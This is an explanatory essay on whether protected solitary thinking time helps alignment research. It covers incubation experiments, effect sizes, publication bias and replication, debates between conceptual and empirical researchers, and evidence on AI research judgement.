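# Protected Solitary Thinking Time in Alignment Research

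## What protected thinking time means and how its effects are measured

Protected thinking time is working time that an organisation sets aside so that a researcher can think about one problem alone, without meetings or messages. Programmers, writers and academics have long asked for it, and so do some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a researcher with six free hours on a Tuesday might have them in two blocks, from nine to twelve and from one to four, or in twelve half-hours scattered between meetings and messages. Most people who recommend protected time would expect the researcher to achieve far more with the two blocks.

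The programmer and investor Graham (2009) gave a widely read version of the argument in *Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule*. Managers divide the day into hours and change tasks every hour, while people who make things prefer units of at least half a day, because an hour is barely enough to get started. A meeting in the middle of the afternoon therefore takes away more useful time than its own length, since it leaves two pieces that are each too short for anything hard. Graham added that someone who knows the afternoon will be broken up is slightly less likely to start anything ambitious in the morning. The computer scientist Parmer (2016) applied the same distinction to research in *Time Management for Researchers*, explaining that a person has to build up a deep mental context before they completely understand a problem.

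### Three ingredients and a chain of causes

A protected block is a stretch of working time in which a researcher is alone with a problem and, by agreement, nobody contacts or schedules them. It combines length, freedom from interruption and solitude. Advice often treats these as one thing, perhaps because they usually occur together. In the 1990s Paul Graham programmed from dinner until about three in the morning, because at night no one could interrupt him. Those hours were long, uninterrupted and solitary, so we can't tell from his experience which of the three properties helped.

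Protected solitary thinking time combines solitude, freedom from interruption and length, but people can have some of these without the others. Two colleagues who spend a morning at a whiteboard with their phones off have length and freedom from interruption, but not solitude. Someone alone at home who answers messages every ten minutes has solitude, but no long uninterrupted stretch. A twenty-minute walk without a phone is solitary and uninterrupted, but short. A rule against messages before noon requires little sacrifice, whereas solitude means losing whatever colleagues would have contributed. The evidence for each is also separate, since an experiment on interruptions provides almost no evidence about whether two people think better than one.

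The usual recommendation rests on a chain of four claims. A long block of time lets a person hold a hard problem's definitions, partial results and failed attempts in mind together. Breaks let the problem incubate, so the next attempt goes better than it would have without a pause. Solitude keeps other people from disrupting either process. Together, these lead to better research results. Each claim sounds plausible, but all four are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to give the whole chain about 41 per cent.

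The links also conflict over breaks. The scattered Tuesday has eleven breaks from the problem, while the tidy one has only lunch. If breaks were all that mattered, the scattered day would be better. Anyone who prefers the long blocks must hold either that reloading a problem eleven times does more harm than the breaks do good, or that a meeting is the wrong kind of break. An experiment could test either claim.

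### The work that the blocks are meant to protect

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. In empirical alignment work, researchers run experiments on existing AI models and get results within hours or weeks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. In conceptual work, researchers try to work out what the alignment problem is and which concepts would solve it. This includes clarifying how an AI system might come to deceive its developers, and proposing safety methods that nobody can yet try out. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes the two kinds of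 work by how people check them. Empirical alignment research resembles normal science, where a disputed interpretation usually makes predictions that a further experiment can test. People check conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it, without a later result to show who was right.

The boundary is not sharp. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) drew an early version of it, and held that the field needs both kinds of research and that some work falls in between. Ideas also cross the boundary. Carlsmith notes that hypotheses about deceptive AI systems began as theory and became testable as the systems improved. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that much of ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking, and gave the example of finding very different published figures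 for how quickly the brain reabsorbs its chemical messengers. A scientist needs more than additional data to interpret such a conflict, so experimenters may also sometimes need quiet time to work out what their results mean.

Slow feedback makes the case for protected time hard to test on the people who most want it. Alignment researchers would like to observe whether a deployed AI system takes harmful actions. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers cannot safely wait to find out, so they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how informative those are. Experts may disagree on that judgement. If it takes more than a year to tell whether a week of conceptual thinking was any good, it is hard to compare weeks spent on two different schedules. Most of the evidence therefore comes from psychology laboratories, where the tasks are small and can be scored quickly.

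### What the experiments ask people to do

The evidence that preceded the experiments was anecdotal, and it has not held up well. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reports that several popular stories have proved false, including those that Coleridge composed *Kubla Khan* and the chemist Kekulé discovered the ring structure of benzene in dreams. The mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of sudden solutions shaped the later theory, but he was describing episodes from nearly thirty years earlier.

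Experimenters use a handful of short tasks instead. One is the insight problem, a puzzle with one solution that usually requires seeing the problem differently. In *Beliefs About Creativity Influence Creative Performance*, 214 secondary-school students in Thailand had ten minutes to solve as many of ten such problems as they could. In one problem, a woman's earring falls into a cup filled with coffee but does not get wet, and the solver has to explain how. The coffee is dry, and the problem is hard because solvers assume without noticing that it is liquid. Classic insight problems usually contain a misleading part of this kind, according to *Assessing creativity independently of language*, although the label covers any task that researchers use to study insight, whether or not the solver has an insight. *The Penny Drops* reports that there are few standard insight problems, that many people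 fail to solve them, and that the answers to the famous ones are online, so experimenters have to discard data from participants who already know them.

The remote associates test is quicker to run. The solver sees three words, such as *cottage*, *blue* and *mouse*, and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them (*cheese*). Psychologists often count it as an insight task, but it fits that category only loosely. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* points out that people sometimes find the answer within seconds, without reaching an impasse, where they have run out of approaches. Scores on the test also don't cluster with scores on other insight tasks. A result from this test may therefore not hold for the earring-in-the-coffee problem.

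The unusual uses task is a divergent thinking task because it has no right answer. Participants list as many uses as they can for a brick or a paperclip, and raters score the number of ideas and their originality. The wording of the instructions affects what the scores measure. Gilhooly notes that some experimenters asked for uses without specifying unusual ones. Participants may then have recalled odd uses they already knew, which raters would have scored as creativity.

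A typical incubation experiment compares two groups on one of these tasks. One group works on the problem for, say, five minutes, does something else for ten, and returns for another five. The control group works for ten minutes without a break. Both groups get the same working time, so extra time on the task can't explain a higher score in the first group, unless participants secretly kept working during the break.

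### Reading the numbers

Researchers usually report the outcome as an effect size called d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that dividing the difference between group averages by the spread of scores lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales. Sio and Ormerod (2009) statistically pooled many studies in their meta-analysis, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, and found an average incubation effect of d = 0.29. If people list ten uses for a brick on average, with a standard deviation of four, an effect of that size equals 1.16 extra uses.

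d can also be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the treated group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. Measured in standard deviations of the scores, the difference between two such people has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The chance that the treated person scores higher is therefore the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d/√2. For d = 0.29, d/√2 is 0.205 and the chance is 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The chance is 64 per cent for d = 0.5 and 71 per cent for d = 0.8. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and it does not mean that the break helped 58 per cent of the people who took it.

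Textbooks call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens warns that these labels are arbitrary, since a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even at d = 0.1. Whether an effect of 0.29 is worthwhile depends on what people give up to take the break and on how closely listing uses for a brick resembles the work they want to improve.

It also depends on whether 0.29 is right. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. According to *Preregistration in practice*, researchers are more likely to write up positive results, reviewers are more likely to recommend them, and other scientists are more likely to cite them. A meta-analysis of published studies has the same bias. Preregistration partly corrects this. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data,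 so they cannot try several analyses and report the most flattering one. Psychologists turned to it after 2011, when a leading journal published experiments that appeared to show people sensing the future. This was embarrassing because the methods closely resembled those of mainstream psychology, as *Study preregistration* recounts.

The strictest form is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is very large. The experiments behind d = 0.29 all predate this reform.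 If the true effect were half as large, a treated person would outscore an untreated one 54 per cent of the time.

The other check is to run the experiment again. A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as is practical with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by other means, for instance with word triples instead of bricks. If a conceptual replication succeeds, it suggests that the idea holds more widely. If it fails, a defender of the idea can always blame the new procedure. That is harder to do after a direct replication, but still possible, because no replication is exact. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the report of a project that retested findings from 164 papers, describes a 2009 study that used President Obama as its example of a leader. It is unclear whether a replication today should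 use Obama again or the current president.

About half of those papers (49.3 per cent) replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that is roughly a fall from d = 0.52 to d = 0.20. At the original size, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group 64 per cent of the time; at the replicated size, 56 per cent. A failed replication does not prove that an effect is absent, and López-Nicolás (2026) found in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to decide either way. When the same analysis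 pooled each pair and corrected for bias, the estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. So when a small early experiment and a large, later, preregistered one disagree about naps or interruptions, the later estimate is usually the better guess.

### From a ten-minute puzzle to a problem that takes months

Better statistics cannot make these tasks more like research. *Introducing the fusion innovation test as a new paradigm* classes remote associates and similar tests as closer to puzzle games than to real-world problem solving. *On the temporality of creative insight* criticizes divergent thinking tests for reducing creativity to one task at one moment, when case studies and interviews show that creative work takes much longer. A puzzle is also fully stated at the start, and the experimenter knows the answer. A researcher who spends months on what it would mean for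 an AI system to be honest may find that the question was badly posed, and nobody knows the answer in advance.

Studies of working professionals are more realistic but lack an objective score. In *The Aha! Glow*, writers and physicists rated the creativity of their own ideas, and these ratings may not match the ideas' true quality.

The mismatch matters most for loading. The earring problem takes one sentence to state and a few seconds to take in, so experiments with puzzles of that size can hardly show whether a three-hour block helps anyone load a problem that fills a notebook. Incubation is easier to study with small problems, but its effect could be larger or smaller in long research projects. Someone who works on a question for six months already spends every night and weekend away from it, so one more planned break may add less than it does for a student given ten minutes to list uses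 for a brick. But the researcher also has far more time to get stuck on a wrong approach, and if breaks help by loosening such fixations, the researcher has more to gain from them.

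## Why some alignment researchers want long solitary thought, and why others doubt it

Requests for long solitary thought come mostly from researchers who believe that nobody has yet stated the alignment problem properly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment theory, advises newcomers to doubt even the field's background assumptions and to expect this to take years. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues that extra researchers barely shorten the time to a solution. John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of the concepts that minds use, believes that most of the field has drifted towards easy problems. Put together, their views give an argument like this:

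1. The field lacks the concepts it would need to state the alignment problem, so it cannot yet proceed as ordinary science does.
2. Finding those concepts takes months or years of continuous thought, most of which has to happen in one person's head.
3. Funders, employers and colleagues reward visible results within months, which draws people away from such thought.
4. Organisations that want someone to find the concepts should therefore give some researchers long periods in which nobody asks them for results.

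None of the three has made the argument in exactly this form. Wentworth's own remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a separate community. The conclusion is also about how researchers work over years, not how they spend their mornings. Researchers can work alone every morning and still take all their assumptions from colleagues, or think independently while arguing at a whiteboard all day. The argument supports protected blocks of time only if independent thinking also needs unbroken hours, and the three offer little evidence on whether it does.

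### What the advocates ask for

Benson-Tilsen worries mainly about deference. Newcomers have to take most things on trust at first, including beliefs about which questions matter, and they can then work for years from assumptions they never examined. As an exercise, Benson-Tilsen recommends proposing a complete design for a safe AI system, looking for the way it would fail, and asking whether that failure rules out a whole class of designs. Benson-Tilsen suggests doing this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. Simply asking what AI should be aligned to doesn't count as real doubt, because people often ask that to avoid learning what others have already found.

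A person can apparently do only a little of this work. Benson-Tilsen estimates having about 0.7 "slots" for serious inquiry, enough to pursue one question for months or years with great effort, but certainly not two. Benson-Tilsen has suggested to perhaps ten people that they take some other job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. Benson-Tilsen does not know whether this has worked for anyone, and guesses that people usually adopt their employer's opinions instead. At five hours a week, one full-time year of thinking would take about seven years. A more expensive idea is to pay newcomers to do original investigation for one to four years, which is the obvious way to test whether they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen expects that most people who try would notice fairly soon that they were getting nowhere.

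Benson-Tilsen also defends playful thinking, which follows curiosity and needs no stated purpose. Someone might stare at a familiar mathematical definition until it looks strange, then change one condition to see what happens. People who feel the urgency of AI risk tend to ask within seconds whether a new idea will help. Almost every idea fails that test, including some that would have become useful after a week's attention. On this account, curiosity draws on knowledge people cannot put into words about what is worth pursuing, so asking them to justify their interest wastes that knowledge. Curiosity also leads people in different directions, which is useful in a field whose members might otherwise share the same mistake.

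Several researchers say they recognise themselves in this account, but it rests on introspection. Some readers objected that the examples draw heavily on mathematics and physics, where a later payoff is easy to imagine. If the account is right, a manager who asks for a report at the end of every protected block would partly defeat its purpose.

### Is the field missing its basic concepts?

Alignment theory seems to be pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its central problems and methods. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers have hardly begun on questions such as what values are. Theorists also list different core difficulties. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, once answered a list by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with 27 disagreements.

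That disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about long solitary work. If the lists conflict, most theorists must be wrong about at least part of the problem, and someone who spends years alone on their own version of it may well have picked the wrong one. Critics add that early alignment theory relied on analogies with evolution and on idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and that the field became grounded in evidence only when people began experimenting with real models. Defenders reply that scientists in every technical discipline study idealised limiting cases.

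If alignment research lacks the concepts it needs, it isn't obvious that researchers should look for them by thought alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Other researchers doubt that anyone needs a general theory first. They expect many partial measures to reduce the risk substantially, as incremental work has done in most other areas.

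### Does the thinking have to happen in one mind?

Soares claims that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares observes that each original thinker instead sets off in a new direction. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double such a person's speed, but a second original thinker adds almost nothing to the first one's progress. Soares reports trying several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, all of which failed.

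A small model shows what the claim depends on. Suppose n researchers each follow a separate path, and path i would take Tᵢ years. The field succeeds when the quickest path does:

time to success = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If every path takes 30 years, the work takes 30 years however many people join. Soares used this example, called it crude, and acknowledged that real paths differ in length. How much they differ strongly affects how much time extra researchers save. If path lengths are independent and spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, the expected time until the first of n researchers finishes is 20 + 20/(n + 1), which is 30 years for one researcher and 24 for four. If a breakthrough is instead equally likely at any moment, however long the researcher has already worked, with an average wait of 30 years, the expected time is 30/n. Four researchers would then need seven and a half years,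 a quarter of the time one would need, even if they never communicated.

Soares's conclusion therefore holds only if progress accumulates slowly along each path rather than arriving by luck. If it does, freeing up time for someone already well along a path could be worth more than hiring. A person who would need 30 years at two good hours a day would need 15 at four, provided that progress depends on the number of good hours and that an organisation can supply the extra ones.

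The usual historical examples of solitary thinkers were less solitary than they seem. Einstein is often cited as someone who stayed with a confusing problem for years, but the mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped him find the geometry that general relativity required. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and received 6,530, while Einstein sent more than 14,500 and received more than 16,200. Nobody in this debate knows what share of these letters was technical. Darwin sent an average of two to three letters a week over sixty years, which is compatible with long stretches alone, since letters can be answered in the evening.

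One reply to Wentworth makes a stronger claim for conversation. Its author, who had watched theoretical neuroscience for years, found that fully engaged discussions between experts with different viewpoints were rare and often critical to progress. People could reach the same criticisms alone, but more slowly. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for experimental safety research, first individually and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 68 per cent of the time, counting only judgements held with strong confidence. Agreement was measured between researchers from different pairs, so the rise doesn't simply reflect partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements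 arose because one person had misread the proposal, a mistake that is hard to notice alone. However, the rise comes partly from discarding unsure answers, and higher agreement doesn't show that the judgements were correct.

### Do visible results crowd out harder work?

Wentworth explains the drift towards easy problems with two imaginary graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. He produces some small, tangible results and so wins further funding. After enough repetitions, the field consists mostly of people like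 Bob, even if Alice's problem mattered more and nobody decided to neglect it.

Wentworth also describes a third graduate, Carol, who notices the core difficulty, sees no way to begin, and turns within seconds to something easier. She then finds a reason why the easier problem was the right one. If this is common, uninterrupted time will not help much, because people like Carol can avoid the hard problem just as well when they are alone. Wentworth therefore emphasizes technical skill, since people who can see a first step have less reason to avoid the problem.

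The selection story is plausible, and some junior researchers say they spent too long chasing papers because short grants required visible progress. But the example depends on the assumption that Bob's work is worthless. One critic replied that theoretical objections have ruled out neither eliciting latent knowledge nor debate, and that researchers often give up at the first apparent obstacle. Another doubted that people flinch from hard problems, since the community rewards anyone who presents a new difficulty. Staying too long with failing ideas may have done as much damage as drifting to easy ones. Several research agendas that leading theorists pursued in 2018 have made little progress since.

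A funder has to weigh the risk of stopping a good direction against the risk of continuing a bad one. Suppose one new direction in ten is good, and a good one succeeds after four years. Funding ten researchers for four years then takes 40 researcher-years per success. Now add a review after six months that stops 80 per cent of the bad directions but also half of the good ones. Ten starts then use about 13 researcher-years and yield half a success on average, or 26 researcher-years per success. Even this harsh review reduces the time per success by about a third. If the reviewers are only guessing, and stop half of all directions, the figure rises to 45, which is worse than having no review.

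The case for years without review depends on how badly reviewers judge unfinished conceptual work. Baig and colleagues found 53 per cent agreement, which is discouraging, but the researchers in that study were judging short proposals, and six months of work would give a reviewer more to judge. The two sides partly agree. A defender of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, disagreed with Benson-Tilsen about the value of mentorship but wanted some participants to have one or two years of funding without a six-month grant deadline.

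### The case for fast feedback

Researchers who run experiments usually give the opposite advice. In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team studying what happens inside AI models, defines a feedback loop as the process from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. Researchers start out confused, and each result suggests the next question, so they can't run all the loops at once. Soares makes a similar point about serial time, but Nanda concludes that researchers should make each loop shorter. A project that needs a hundred loops takes about three months if each lasts a day, and almost two years if each lasts a week.

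Nanda also advises researchers to "fail fast", by asking how they could find out as soon as possible that a direction is doomed. For example, a project might have two necessary steps, one that takes a week and has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and another that takes ten weeks and has a 10 per cent chance. The expected duration is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 weeks if the short step comes first, and 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 weeks if the long one does. The chance of success is the same in either order.

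This style of work is now part of how newcomers learn the field. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teaches its fellows to prioritise information gain and design fast experimental loops, and recommends essays by Nanda, Ethan Perez and Jacob Steinhardt. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) recommends making many quick attempts, meeting weekly with messages in between, and asking for help early. Nanda recommends a weekly review, and considers mentors a good source of explanations that a researcher hasn't thought of.

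Experience with sparse autoencoders, Nanda's former focus, helps explain why some researchers doubt the value of long solitary thought. These tools break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them, mostly measuring how accurately they reconstructed that activity. After months of improving the tools on this measure, the researchers still knew little about whether they were useful. They learned far more by trying the tools on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing, and then gave the work lower priority. The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. It acknowledges that the most important discoveries may come from undirected exploration, and that part of the field should pursue it, but expects researchers to do too much of it because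 they enjoy it.

Much of this advice concerns different work from Benson-Tilsen's. Nanda wrote *How I think about my research process* for interpretability researchers and hoped it would help in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". Perez addressed highly experimental research on language models. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview with Henry Sleight, Perez claims no especially strong intuitions about alignment and describes picking a topic that seems important and getting started. Perez later suggested that the dispute is partly about whether the field is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. Quick execution adds more when good agendas are waiting for someone to work on them, and mostly produces papers when they are not.

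Conceptual work can have quick feedback too. In *My most common advice for junior researchers*, Lawrence Chan (2026) recommends fast sanity checks, including for theory, and gives an example from the study of neural networks. According to one hypothesis, a network works better on new data if its training ended in a broad valley, where small changes to the network hardly increase its error. Researchers tried to measure breadth with the Hessian, the table of the error's second derivatives. But every second derivative of x⁴ + y⁴ is zero at the bottom of the valley, so the measure cannot distinguish this valley from a flat plain. Anyone who knows calculus can find the problem in a minute, alone and without a computer. Benson-Tilsen's exercise of breaking one's own proposals works similarly. The two camps agree more about frequent criticism than one would expect from their slogans. They disagree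 mainly about whether a researcher must also show results to somebody else.

Nanda also advises researchers to separate deciding what to do from doing it, and to take time to reflect without feeling that they must constantly produce results. Chan likewise warns that a five-minute check has gone too far if it turns into three hours of building software. Weekly meetings are compatible with free mornings, but they are harder to combine with four years without any demand for progress.

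### Does AI make human conceptual thought more or less valuable?

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Those problems had exact statements and a way to check proofs, while conceptual alignment work usually has neither. The organisers of AFFINE, a retreat for alignment theory, conclude that people should shift their effort towards framing questions. They expect AI to keep improving faster at solving well-specified problems than at deciding what the problem is, and they point out that people find it very hard to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. On this view, people who understand the alignment problem become more valuable as AI improves, because their judgement limits how much useful work AI can do.

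Experiments on research judgement partly support this view. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight AI research tasks to 20 models and 24 human experts. Each participant designed experiments for the same coding agent to run, with up to 40 hours of computing on one processor, and interpreted the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used that computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the study did not measure skill at choosing a problem, because the tasks supplied it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. In Baig and colleagues' comparisons of safety proposals, the best model chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for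 other researchers.

The same studies also support the opposite reading, that human conceptual thought is losing value. The experts in *TasteVal* had the scoring rule even when it was hidden from the model, so the comparison understates the model's ability. With only four tasks, the drop in the model's efficiency was also not statistically significant. Even if hiding the rule does halve a model's efficiency, that efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the loss would equal roughly three months of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the human submissions either. Baig and colleagues think future models could also close the gap in judging proposals.

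AI also changes how experimenters divide their time. If a ten-day project consists of two days of thinking and eight of programming, and AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days and thinking accounts for 71 per cent of it. Interruptions to thinking would then delay the project proportionally more, at least until AI does the thinking as well. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something like protected thinking time on a model, making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced a large amount of text or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, and it more often predicted results and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. However, the confidence interval included no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent.

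The two readings differ most over long investments. *TasteVal* found that models' final scores relative to experts' doubled about every 14.6 months, a slower rate than for efficiency. At that rate, the relative scores would grow almost tenfold during a four-year grant. Nobody has measured a similar trend for conceptual alignment work, but a newcomer who starts such a grant today could plausibly find that AI has overtaken the project before it ends. Carlsmith proposes first automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate conceptual work safely. If that happens, human conceptual thought matters most in the near future, while people still have to decide what to ask of AI systems and whether to believe the answers. That would favour giving experienced conceptual researchers more protected time now over paying beginners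 for four years.

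## Setting a problem aside: the incubation effect

Anyone who schedules protected blocks of time also schedules the gaps between them. If setting a problem aside makes the next attempt go better, researchers should plan those gaps as deliberately as the blocks, and someone who is stuck should probably stop for a while. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on this, and on average a break seems to help a little. They disagree about why, and the reason matters because someone who needs to forget a bad idea may want a different kind of break from someone who needs a new one.

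### Work, break, return

An incubation experiment compares people who take a break with people who work for the same total time without one. Seabrook and Dienes stress in *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect* that this comparison requires no assumptions about what happens in the mind during the break. Any benefit might come simply from interrupting the work.

Suppose a solver has a 5 per cent chance of finding the answer in each minute of work, and breaks have no effect. Someone who works for five minutes, takes a break and works for five more has a 40 per cent chance of success, while someone who stops after the first five minutes has a 23 per cent chance. An experimenter comparing the two would wrongly conclude that breaks nearly double the success rate. Comparing the first person with someone who works for ten minutes without a break avoids this mistake, because both have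 a 40 per cent chance.

Although both groups work for the same time, a ten-minute break means that one group needs twenty minutes in all and the control group only ten. The experiment therefore shows whether a break improves the work that follows it, but not whether the break is better than ten more minutes of work. In the example, the solver would do better to keep working. Twenty minutes of continuous work would give a 64 per cent chance of success, whereas a break with an effect of d = 0.29 would raise the chance from 40 to only about 52 per cent, if progress is normally distributed and people solve the puzzle once their progress passes a certain threshold.

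That changes once the solver is stuck. If the chance of success falls to 1 per cent a minute after the first ten minutes, ten more minutes of work raise the overall chance only from 40 to 46 per cent, and the break is the better choice. A researcher can also do other necessary work during the break, which further reduces the time lost.

### How large the effect is

The standard meta-analysis is still *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, which pooled 117 studies. Some had found higher solution rates after a break and others had found no effect. The average effect size was 0.29, but it varied widely by task. For divergent thinking tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, it was 0.65, which means a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who did not about 68 per cent of the time. Verbal and visual insight problems benefited less, and their combined average must lie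 below 0.29. This is awkward for advocates of protected time in alignment research, who mostly hope that someone will see the problem differently, since that sounds more like solving an insight problem than listing uses for a brick.

Sio and Ormerod also found that the effect was larger when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break, and smaller when a demanding task filled the break. To their surprise, an easy task during the break worked better than rest for verbal insight problems, possibly because easy tasks encourage mind wandering. These are comparisons between studies, though, and experimenters who allowed a long first attempt may also have chosen harder problems. The link between longer first attempts and a larger effect is therefore suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned people to short or long first attempts would provide.

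*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 195 effect sizes from 52 studies of creative tasks, found a slightly higher average effect of d = 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). That interval includes the older figure, so the two analyses roughly agree on the size of the effect. Unlike the 2009 analysis, the newer one found similar benefits whether or not the task that filled the break was demanding. The effect depended instead on the cues that solvers had seen, such as helpful or misleading hints. The common advice to choose an undemanding break therefore has weaker support than it had in 2009.

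Publication bias has probably inflated both averages. It is unlikely to explain all of the 0.65 average for divergent thinking, but it could more easily explain a small effect on insight problems.

### What a break might do

Psychologists have proposed at least six explanations. Several could be true at once, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | What happens during the break | Result that would support it |
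|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A wrong approach fades, so the solver starts afresh | Breaks help only people who have had time to get stuck |
| Chance cues | Something the solver comes across suggests the answer | Breaks help only when they contain something relevant |
| Recovery from fatigue | Tired mental abilities recover | A break before any work does not help |
| Covert conscious work | People secretly keep thinking about the problem | They do worse on the task that fills the break |
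| Spreading activation | Ideas linked to the problem stay slightly active in memory and activate others | The answer becomes easier to recall even for people who have not solved the problem |
| Unconscious work | The mind keeps pursuing the goal without awareness | A break helps even before any conscious work |

There is reasonable evidence that breaks help people forget a wrong approach. Gilhooly describes an experiment in which the psychologist Steven Smith gave people word problems with either helpful or misleading cues. People who had failed with a misleading cue were more likely to succeed after a break if they could no longer remember the cue, and they forgot more cues after longer breaks. But the wrong approach may not need to fade at all. In an experiment by Segal, people worked on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck, then spent four or twelve minutes doing a crossword or browsing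 newspapers. The break helped, but neither its length nor the difficulty of the activity made a difference. If a wrong idea had to fade gradually, twelve minutes should have worked better than four. Segal concluded that people only need to turn their attention away for a moment.

Seabrook and Dienes suspected that a break matters only because people come back in a different frame of mind. They gave 60 students anagrams such as OKMNEY. A third of the answers were animals, a third fruit or vegetables, and a third neither. Before each of two sessions, the students spent seven minutes on a word search, with animals hidden in one and fruit and vegetables in the other. None of the hidden words was the answer to an anagram, and the students thought the word searches were part of a separate experiment. They worked on some anagrams for fifteen seconds in each session, and on others for thirty unbroken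 seconds in the second.

The break helped only with anagrams related to one of the word searches. Seabrook and Dienes estimated that, after adjusting for practice, it raised the solution rate for related anagrams still unsolved after fifteen seconds by 13 percentage points. For unrelated anagrams, the estimated effect of the same break was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. When an unsolved anagram's category had just become relevant, students solved it in the next fifteen seconds 50 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when its category had just stopped being relevant.

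This is good evidence that a change of context can produce an incubation effect without any hidden thinking, but it is less clear that the change helps much. Combining the average solution rates, students solved roughly 68 per cent of the related anagrams when they split the thirty seconds between two contexts, and 65 per cent when they did not. The unbroken work took place entirely in the second session, when students had had more practice, so the real gain may be larger. But the experimenters had also got the students thinking about the right category, which an ordinary break, such as a walk, doesn't usually do.

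Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, hypothesize that people get stuck because misleading ideas become tied to the setting where they first arose. A new setting should therefore make those ideas less likely to return. A researcher could easily test this by moving to another room.

Chance cues can also help when they are more direct. In *Examining tasks and contexts that facilitate the experience of incubation*, Needham (2004) found that students solved more difficult anagrams after a break that included a hint towards the answer. Yet people often fail to notice such hints. In an earlier experiment that Seabrook and Dienes discuss, seeing the answers to unsolved problems during the break helped people only when they deliberately used those answers as clues. A chance remark at lunch is therefore probably more likely to help someone who is looking for clues.

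### Breaks before any work has begun

All of these experiments used delayed incubation, where the break follows a first attempt. In immediate incubation, people read the instructions, do something else, and then start. They have no wrong approach to forget and haven't yet tired themselves out. If the break still helps, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

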